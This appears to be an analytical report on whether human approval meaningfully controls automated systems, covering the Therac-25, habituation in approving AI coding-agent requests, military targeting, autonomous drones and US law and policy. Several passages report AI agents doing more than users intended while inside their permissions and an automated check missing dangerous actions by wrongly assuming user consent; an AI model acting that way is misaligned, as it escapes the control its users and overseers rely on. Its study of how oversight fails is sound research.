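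When the machine detected what its software treated as a minor fault, it paused and displayed the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. The operator could press P to proceed up to five times before the machine required a full reset. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 faults on some days. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. She also testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

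In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter, pressed return to move through the other settings and started the beam. The machine gave the patient a huge overdose, then paused with "Malfunction 54" and wrongly showed that he had received far too little radiation, so she pressed P to proceed. He was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, received 16,500 to 25,000 according to later simulations, and died five months later.

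It is hard to blame the operator for pressing P, since a more conscientious person might well have done the same. At 40 harmless pauses a day, an operator working 250 days a year would press the key 10,000 times without hurting anyone. Nothing in the message distinguished the dangerous pause from the rest, and the dose on the screen suggested that the patient needed more.

People sometimes continued to trust the Therac-25 even after it had visibly injured a patient. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that kept treating a woman with the machine after red stripes appeared on her hip.

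An older model, the Therac-20, had related software faults but injured nobody, because its hardware interlocks did not depend on the software or the operator. The Therac-25's designers had replaced many such interlocks with software checks. After the accidents, the manufacturer added hardware safeguards.

### Approving what AI agents do

Programmers who use AI coding agents now face a similar stream of requests. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

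Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so approval rates alone don't show whether people are careless. To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

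Anthropic ran this study to support making the automated check the default. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within a session, because they were just as low at the start.

In the same study, adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software missed (5%), compared with about 15% of those it caught. The testers and the software therefore tended to miss the same commands.

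Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This is encouraging for intent checks, which also cover the whole action. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something shorter, and the figures don't show how many of the rejected plans were bad.

People also seem to habituate over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

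The agents may have improved during those months, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. Better code would also draw fewer comments, since reviewers often comment to point out faults. The drop in comments is therefore weaker evidence of habituation than Yu and colleagues suggest. They think a reviewer who merely trusted the code more would still inspect it as closely. Telling the two explanations apart would require a count of the faults that reviewers missed.

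People who get tired of approving requests often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In the terms used for weapons, these users move from consent, where they approve each action before it happens, to veto, where the agent acts unless they stop it.

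An agent can also go beyond what people intended while staying within its permissions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the workspace they had permission to use but did more than anyone had asked. A commander who clears software to task any drone in a valley could likewise find that it does more with those drones than anyone asked.

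### A day with 1,000 targets

As an illustration, suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in a day and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each target, catches 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 5% of the valid ones.

The first reviewer catches 6 of the 20 wrong targets and misses 14. A second, equally good reviewer who works independently catches 30% of those 14, leaving about 10. But if both read the same outdated record, the second may catch nothing new. The table also includes a slower review, which assumes that an hour per target allows time for a fresh picture and raises the share of errors caught to 70%.

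| Review | Wrong targets left | Valid targets stopped | People on duty at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| One reviewer, ten minutes | 14 | 49 | 7 |
| Two independent reviewers, ten minutes each | 10 | 96 | 14 |
| Two reviewers with the same stale record | 14 | 49 to 96 | 14 |
| One reviewer, one hour | 6 | 49 | 42 |

With eight-hour shifts, keeping seven people on duty around the clock takes 21 people, and keeping 42 on duty takes about 125. Supplying the 1,000 fresh pictures would be harder than staffing the shifts.

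Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 30% of wrong targets. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would miss about 17 of the 20. With 21 people sharing the work, each would review about 48 targets in a shift, which is close to the point at which the testers had become much less alert. On average, only one of those 48 would be wrong.

With a single reviewer per target, reviewers would stop 55 targets, 49 of them by mistake. A commander who saw that record might tell reviewers to stop fewer targets, and the easiest way to comply is to check less. It would be better to separately record the 6 wrong targets that were caught and ask how reviewers identified them.

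### Whether the check becomes a ritual

In *Military Times*, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, uses the Therac-25 to argue that people who only approve a machine's proposals are no safeguard, and that giving them that job is "a design failure". He thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than none because it creates confidence without control. The studies of coding agents mostly support his claim about approval. *Who Does What?* adds that some research has found that forcing functions make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

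The usual response is to ask people for confirmation less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of requests by 84% by letting its agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace where it can do little damage. Much of the work before a strike, including sorting images and comparing munitions, can be done in a sandbox, though the strike itself can't. If officers don't have to confirm those steps, they may have more attention left for the strike. The same paper notes that most requests show only a raw command on one line, so what people see could also be improved.

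Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that the current model of oversight can't work when targeting happens at machine speed, but wants allied governments to redesign it rather than abandon it. He points to British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law and a policy adviser answers "should we?" Giving that second question to someone who doesn't also have to check coordinates might keep it from becoming a formality.

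An army can test whether its check has become a ritual by planting false targets in the queue, locked so that no one can strike them, and counting how many its officers stop. About 80 planted targets would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 30% to within roughly ten percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, which would also require few resources. If the catch rate stayed near zero despite these measures, Dickerson would be right about that checkpoint, and the army should remove it.

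### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

An intent check could easily create a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The form shows the officer's name and her purpose in her own words, but the analyst who didn't update the entry and the leaders who demanded more targets may appear nowhere. The tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, came close to being one.

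In the hiring experiment, telling people about the AI's errors significantly increased checking, but stressing their responsibility did not. This offers little support for naming one accountable person as a way to make people more careful. Naming someone may still be useful for finding out what happened.

A fair rule would depend on what the officer could have known. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* treats weak automation bias, in which a person fails to consult readily accessible contrary evidence, as plausibly negligent. By that standard, an officer would be at fault for ignoring a recent picture of a school yard, but not if the screen showed only an approved entry.

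Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability with doctors, because hospitals and developers can monitor a system's performance across many cases and a doctor under time pressure can't. The military equivalents would be the office that maintains the target database, the system's supplier, and the commander who set the daily number of strikes.

### Better data instead of more checking

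In the example with 1,000 targets, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% would leave 10 wrong targets, the same result as adding two independent reviewers, without rejecting any valid targets. The Therac-20's interlocks likewise protected patients better than repeated key presses could. An army that can fund only one should probably choose better data and testing over more reviewers.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with an automated check. Users may have chosen the two modes for different kinds of work, so the automated check may not explain the whole difference.

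But software is weakest at judging intent. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check, a second stage of review reduced the share of harmless actions it blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous ones it missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that staff examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

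Even a perfectly accurate database that correctly identified a bridge would not show that the commander wants it left standing for two more hours. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Software could reasonably check whether the facts are current, leaving the officer to judge whether the action serves its purpose. She would then face far fewer prompts and be less fatigued by them.

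### The cost of stopping good strikes

Stopping a valid strike can also kill people. A launcher left intact may fire on a town hours later, and no count of the confirmation step's errors will include the residents killed.

People do reject good advice when asked to check it. In the heart study, the AI was right on nine of the first ten sounds, but doctors working with it got only 81% right. They must have rejected between about a tenth of the AI's right answers, if none of them corrected its one mistake, and about a fifth, if all of them did. Even the lower figure is about twice the 5% in the example.

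With one reviewer per target in that example, the check stops about eight valid targets for each wrong one. A second independent reviewer catches four more wrong targets and stops about 47 more valid ones, or roughly 11 for each wrong one. Whether adding the second reviewer is worthwhile depends on the target. A fuel depot will still be there tomorrow, so a mistaken stop delays the strike by a day, while a wrong strike can kill dozens of people and can't be undone. For a launcher preparing to fire, the harms from the two errors are much closer, because a mistaken stop may give it time to fire.

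The trade-off improves if a reviewer's doubt puts a target on hold instead of cancelling it. If a new picture could confirm 45 of the 49 valid targets within an hour, the check would prevent six wrong strikes while delaying 45 valid ones and losing four.

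## When there is no time or connection to ask a person

Putting a doubtful target on hold works only if there is time to wait and a connection to the weapon. A ship's crew may have only seconds before a missile hits, and the enemy may jam a drone pilot's radio link.

### How long people have

In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of USS Gravely, an American destroyer in the Red Sea. Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it seconds before impact. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of one such missile at about 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile covers a mile in just over five seconds. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that American ships had previously stopped these missiles at eight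 miles or more, a distance that takes about 42 seconds to cover at the same speed.

Drones in Ukraine face a different problem, because jamming can cut their link to the pilot. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) explains that pilots still fly the drones by hand most of the way, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, that stretch is the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover in 4 to 36 seconds. Without that link, the pilot couldn't answer a question even if the drone had an hour of flight left.

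An operator controlling a group of drones has limited attention for each one. Euromaidan Press reports that a pilot struggles to fly more than five drones at once, while AI could control hundreds. One person supervising 100 drones for half an hour has 18 seconds for each.

A full intent check might take 15 minutes.

| Situation | Time available | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile a mile from a ship | 5 seconds | Notice the alarm |
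| Missile eight miles from a ship | 42 seconds | Ask whether friendly aircraft are nearby |
| Jammed drone on its final approach | 4 to 36 seconds | Nothing, because no message gets through |
| 100 drones with one supervisor | 18 seconds per drone | Glance at one picture |
| Nuclear missile | Under 30 minutes from launch to impact | Look for a second source, if the warning comes early enough |
| Planned strike on a building | Hours or days | Complete the intent check |

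### Approving an attack in advance

Advance authorisation lets people make the decision while they still have time to think about it. Suppose a commander wants to stop an armoured column from reaching a river crossing before dawn, and expects the enemy to jam her drones. She approves attacks only on tracked military vehicles, in a ten-square-kilometre area of the valley, between 2 and 4 a.m. The drones may make at most eight attacks, must leave alone any vehicle they can't classify, and must fly home at 4. After launch, each drone checks any vehicle its camera detects against these limits, and attacks only if the attack would satisfy all of them.

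Deveraux proposes that staffs work through a checklist before launching such a weapon, covering flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and why autonomy is necessary, such as poor communications or a lack of air support. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* likewise calls for a weapon to complete engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input.

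*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) compares having commanders decide in advance to an advance care directive, in which a patient decides what doctors should do if she later can't say. Devitt reasons that people can't speed up careful thought, but they can do it earlier. Before signing such a directive, commanders would rehearse with the system in simulation. They would slow the simulation down for a fast system, such as a cyber defence, until they could work through each of its decisions, and speed it up for a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, because nobody can concentrate on an empty sea for weeks.

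The commander can do much of an intent check at this stage. She can write down why she wants the column stopped and what would make the attack wrong, and her staff can turn those reasons against it into conditions for stopping the attack. But she can't yet see the particular vehicle that a drone will find at 3 a.m.

### Ship guns and air-defence rules

Navies have accepted this arrangement for decades. According to the US Navy's *MK 15*, Phalanx entered service in 1980 and can search for, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed them. Deveraux notes that such defensive systems have no targets for most of the time they are on, and that operators eventually turn them off or switch them back to a mode that needs approval.

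The risk from Phalanx is limited because the gun covers only a small area around the ship, few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 1,100 km/h, and a full magazine lasts about 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire. Phalanx is also the last layer of defence. If the ship detects a missile eight miles out, the crew has time for at least a short question, so better radar can sometimes do more for human control than a better confirmation screen.

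Air-defence commanders give similar advance approval to human crews by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may also fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they haven't identified as friendly. A commander who expects friendly aircraft to return can tighten the status, if the message reaches the crews.

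The self-defence exception applies under every status. Even under the strictest one, a battery can therefore fire on a false track that seems to be heading for it, like the one that led a Patriot crew to shoot down the British Tornado.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

In the simplest kind of automatic terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target on her video screen and the software keeps steering towards it if the link fails. Because she picks the specific target, her unit can still complete an intent check before she hands over control. Jamming only stops her from calling off the attack in the last few seconds.

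Other drones can pick the target as well. One is the Bumblebee, made by Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, the drone's AI helps it distinguish a target, lock on and steer to it, and it can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider reports in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) that operators had directed it towards a specific place. LB.ua reports that the wreckage showed it had selected its own target. Katola (2026) explains in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators could tell this partly because the drone's object-recognition code was unencrypted.

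CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, so the deaths don't show that the software mistook civilians for soldiers. A piloted drone could have crashed there too. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and nobody has published the Russian operators' orders. But whoever chose a city as the search area accepted that almost any failure could kill bystanders, whatever target the software was set to find.

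### When the situation changes

An officer who approves an attack in advance confirms her intent for the situation she expects. In the valley, the column might turn back at 2:30, and destroying it would then no longer protect the crossing. The crews might surrender. A farmer might flee down the same road on a tracked bulldozer, or friendly troops might arrive early. A person watching live video could notice any of these changes. A drone will react only to the changes its designers prepared it for, and jamming can block an order to return.

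Limits on area and time reduce this risk by giving the drone fewer chances to meet something unexpected. If a group of drones searches an area continuously, the expected number of mistaken attacks is roughly

N = r × A × t

where r is the number of mistaken attacks per square kilometre per hour, A is the area and t is the time. Let r be 0.002. Searching 50 square kilometres for six hours gives N = 0.6, or about a 45% chance of at least one mistaken attack. Searching ten square kilometres for two hours gives 0.04, or about 4%.

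Deveraux cites Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, on a small flying munition from the 1990s that searched for its own targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

Tighter limits also reduce the number of real targets the drones find, roughly in proportion. To get fewer mistakes for each enemy vehicle destroyed, a commander has to choose a place with few civilians or a class of target that is hard to mistake for something else. For example, the American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine, but ignored surface ships. This is harder on land. Deveraux suggests letting drones over an enemy supply route attack any group of three or more vehicles, but families fleeing a town often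 travel in groups too.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from repeated errors. If the software mistakes one bulldozer for a tank, it will probably make the same mistake with the next, and a cap of eight would stop it before it had attacked every bulldozer in a construction depot.

The time limit is probably the most dependable when the link is down, because a drone needs only a clock to obey it. The area limit requires the drone to know where it is, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation as well as the radio. The safe action should also be the default, because an order may not reach the drone. The commander's drones should therefore go home unless they receive permission to stay.

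### The argument for speed

Delay also kills people. Suppose an enemy gun is firing four shells a minute at a town. A 15-minute check lets it fire 60 more, and the officer who insisted on the check is partly responsible for the harm they do. Faster machines can also win engagements. If both sides use drones to hunt each other's artillery, and only one side waits for approval, that side will lose its guns first and then its infantry.

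Jamming strengthens the argument. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of successfully engaging its target from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need about 13 drones to hit ten vehicles, instead of 50 to 100. The extra flights cost money and keep pilots near the front for longer. Worse, if an army requires a live connection for every attack, its enemy can stop the attacks with a jammer.

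Soldiers in danger also have less attention to spare. Deveraux imagines a soldier with a tablet supervising a swarm of drones that protect the unit by ramming enemy drones. If attackers are about to overrun the position, that soldier is more useful with a rifle. Deveraux thinks such emergencies justify acting with less certainty about a target than a planned strike would need, and that the same already applies to artillery.

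This is a convincing case for letting machines intercept missiles and for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a pilot has chosen. It is weaker for drones that search for their own targets. CSIS's percentages measure whether the drone engaged its target, not whether the target was the right one. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational reason for autonomy, but points out that nobody can then recall the weapon if it goes wrong. Valle says full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

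### Time pressure that commanders choose

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent shortages of time from induced ones. A missile approaching a ship creates an inherent shortage, while superiors who expect their staff to keep up with the software create an induced one.

Their example is Gaza. Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, that "there is no time to delve deep into the target", and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. If these anonymous accounts are right, the army could have made more time for checks fairly easily. Checking 100 targets a day for 15 minutes each would take only about three officers, not counting the work of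 getting fresh intelligence.

Fixed targets rarely justify a rushed strike. The school in Minab had stood behind its wall for about a decade and would still have been there after an hour's delay. The side that starts a war chooses the date, so it can recheck its list of buildings before the first strike.

Commanders value surprise because an enemy who survives the first hour will move his aircraft and commanders. That is a good reason to strike many targets at once, but not to skip the checks beforehand, and it hardly applies to a minor building, which cannot move. When a target may escape, the staff can sometimes check it while the weapon is on its way. If a missile flies for an hour and its crew can still reach it, the staff can use that time to look for a reason to divert it.

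ARI quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that in many cases people could stay in charge without much delay by approving the targets and leaving the steering to the weapon. A commander who wants to skip the check should therefore have to say what she would lose by waiting. In the case of the gun shelling the town, she could say that the shelling would continue while she waited.

### Nuclear warning

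Early warning of a nuclear attack always leaves little time to respond, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Amoroso and colleagues put the usual time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes. Detecting the launch, assessing the warning, reaching the leader and deciding what to do must all fit into that time.

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will detect launches sooner and give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would need time to verify the AI's answer. If the software saves three minutes but people need five to check its answer, the leader has two minutes less to think.

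Skipping the verification would be reckless even with very accurate software. A system that checked the sky for attacks once a minute and gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks would still give one about every 69 days. It might also make errors that no person would make, so experience with human mistakes would not prepare anyone for them. Software that can't explain its answer also takes longer to check.

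Advance authorisation is not a solution for nuclear strikes. Its limits on area, time and number of attacks keep a mistake small, but no such limit makes a mistaken nuclear strike tolerable. The major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make the decision to launch one. But a person with only a few minutes may do little more than approve what the system reports, although Petrov did resist a false alarm.

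Part of this time pressure is a choice too. The missile's flight time is fixed, but a leader has to decide before impact only if the country plans to launch its own missiles before they can be destroyed. A country with submarines that could retaliate afterwards can wait to see whether the warning was true.

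## What law and military policy require of human approval

The law on the conduct of war places duties on the people who plan and decide attacks, but no treaty states outright that a person must approve each attack. Military policy adds requirements for these people's weapons and training. An officer who clicks "approve" without checking anything would breach some of these rules and comply fully with others.

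### The duty to verify

The main legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

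The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. But Hudson points out that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, also requires them to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks.

States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, counting military as well as humanitarian considerations. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide can check very little, but a staff planning to bomb a barracks next week can get a new image of it. If nobody tries to get one, an officer's approval of the strike does not make up for that failure.

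An officer who approves a strike in a second can also be acting lawfully. Staff can share the work of verification, so the officer may rely on analysts who checked the barracks that afternoon and honestly reported what they found. If nobody has checked the barracks for six years, studying the old entry for 15 minutes doesn't help much. Bode (2025) makes a similar point about control in general in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, arguing that a person placed only at the end of the process gives the "nominal appearance" of control. She adds that concentrating on that person draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data.

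Bode also warns, citing the lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey among others, that cognitive biases may in practice leave more of the decision to the machine. Automation bias is presumably no excuse under Article 57, because a check was still feasible even if the officer didn't think to make it.

Better software may raise the legal standard. If Maven can compare a database entry with recent intelligence in seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible. A high volume of strikes may lower the standard, since a staff with 1,000 targets to strike in a day can do less to check each one. But the better reading is that a commander should order no more strikes than his staff can check, at least where waiting would do little harm. Otherwise he could escape the duty by ordering more strikes.

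The law also requires a limited intent check. Under the protocol, a building or bridge is a military objective only if destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Someone therefore has to know what the strike would achieve. But destroying a bridge two hours too early may still offer some military advantage, so the strike can be lawful even if it ruins the commander's plan.

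### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Read literally, this is a requirement for designers. A weapon complies if its operator could study the target and refuse to attack, even if she never does. Other parts of the directive require anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, and require the armed services to certify that operators have had suitable training. Approving an attack carelessly could breach the duty of care, but the directive doesn't specify how long an operator must take, what evidence she must review or what questions she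 must answer before approving one.

It doesn't define "appropriate" either. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship from a missile and a planned strike on a building need different rules. But the vagueness also makes it very hard to show that a particular approval fell short.

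The Pentagon classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

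Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, so a developer can avoid it by making an operator select each target, provided the weapon has no autonomous mode. The definition doesn't require the operator to select carefully. A drone that finds a tank, shows it to an operator and waits for approval would probably qualify as semi-autonomous even if its operators approved every target.

Approval in advance is harder to classify. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The commander who cleared drones to attack any tracked military vehicle in a valley approved a class of targets, so her drones would be autonomous and need the senior review. In a less clear case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether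 the original approval allows the drones to hunt for the individual tanks.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it can cover a missile but not the software that recommended the missile's target. An officer who approves Maven's recommendations without reading them may breach the law of war but does not breach the directive's rules on weapon design and review.

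The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover decision support because they apply to AI in general. They call on personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but this requirement depends largely on the word "appropriate", which is again undefined.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support systems and require lawyers to review each one as a "means or method of warfare", as they already do for weapons. The lawyers could check whether a staff can verify targets at the pace the Pentagon is buying the software to reach. Extending the directive could burden harmless programs with paperwork, because decision support includes software that plans fuel deliveries. Limiting the extension to software that nominates targets or recommends force would avoid most of that paperwork.

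The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would cover more systems. It would, according to Hudson, have the Pentagon apply its AI policy to any system that helps or significantly shapes the planning of operations, the development of targets, the choice of weapons or recommendations to engage, and Maven is used for all four.

### American policy in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for adoption at "wartime speed", as ARI reports. The requirement for appropriate human judgment seems to have remained in place, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that his January memo "apparently removed" it. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which implies that the directive was still in force, and that summer *U.S. Senate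 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the requirement as already established.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its 2023 directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version is probably still the best guide to its policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human input.

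The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. A system whose operator has only a veto could meet that definition, so the definition does not require anyone to consent to each attack. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, which could cover automation bias but does not have to.

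On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027. They need Congress to create it formally, but according to their memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

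The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly. The published wording does not mention human judgment, but a mission statement would not normally contain detailed rules on approval. Who writes the doctrine matters more. The Senate committee's draft of the defence bill would make a similar command responsible for developing doctrine and for joint training. If that happens, the new headquarters could have more influence over how long an operator studies a target than the word "appropriate" has had.

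### The dispute with Anthropic

In January Hegseth also ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply chain risk". Its competitor OpenAI then agreed to the government's terms. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

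According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic's safeguard on weapons ruled out those that select and engage targets with no human involvement. A click counts as human involvement, so the safeguard would not have prevented an officer from blindly approving a target that Claude had helped identify.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who may set limits. The White House memorandum stresses an unbroken chain of command from elected leaders to the troops, and on that view a company should not decide how the military fights. The argument for letting suppliers set conditions is stronger if the law is unclear. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law "does not clearly restrict" weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

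In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), former officials say the memorandum was a response to this dispute. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Under one of those policies, no supplier may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on unless the government knows and approves.

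A supplier's refusal may have little practical effect, because the military can use another model. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war. That work helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

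### Proposals in Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June. The table draws on Just Security's comparison of the bills and covers whether an officer could comply just by clicking "approve."

| Sponsors | Requirement most relevant to approval | Would a click be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Sort AI by how much human judgment is needed to limit risks to life | It depends on the category |
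| Schiff | Operators assess whether outputs comply with American and international law | No |
| Gillibrand | Uncertain or anomalous outputs get extra human review | Possibly, if the system flags nothing |
| Slotkin | Evidence that a system makes no more errors than trained people | This tests the system, not the approval |
| Kelly | Training and design that help operators understand the situation | Not if the operator doesn't understand it |
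| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects military skills and performance | The bill sets no rule for approvals |

None of the bills fully defines meaningful human control or settles how much time and information an operator needs. Slotkin's standard, which compares a system's performance with that of trained people, is the easiest to measure. Maven would have failed it in early tests, where it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But a system could meet the standard and still recommend a school as a target, because trained people using the same outdated database would make the same mistake.

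The Senate committee's draft of the defence bill, which it finished in June, mostly follows the Coons and Reed bill. According to Liang, the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a small but important change from the directive, which requires only that a weapon allow such judgment. If an officer always clicked without looking, the Pentagon would fail to meet the committee's requirement even if the weapon satisfied the directive's design rule.

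The draft still leaves "appropriate" largely undefined, but it would make a breach easier to prove. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds, so even a strict testing rule might have little effect.

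The House version is shorter and leaves more for the Pentagon to decide. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The June draft is therefore better evidence of what senators wanted than of what the law will require.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Oliverio reports that witnesses told members human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three researchers among its witnesses. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so members may have heard less about the drawbacks of stricter rules.

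#### Certification and pauses

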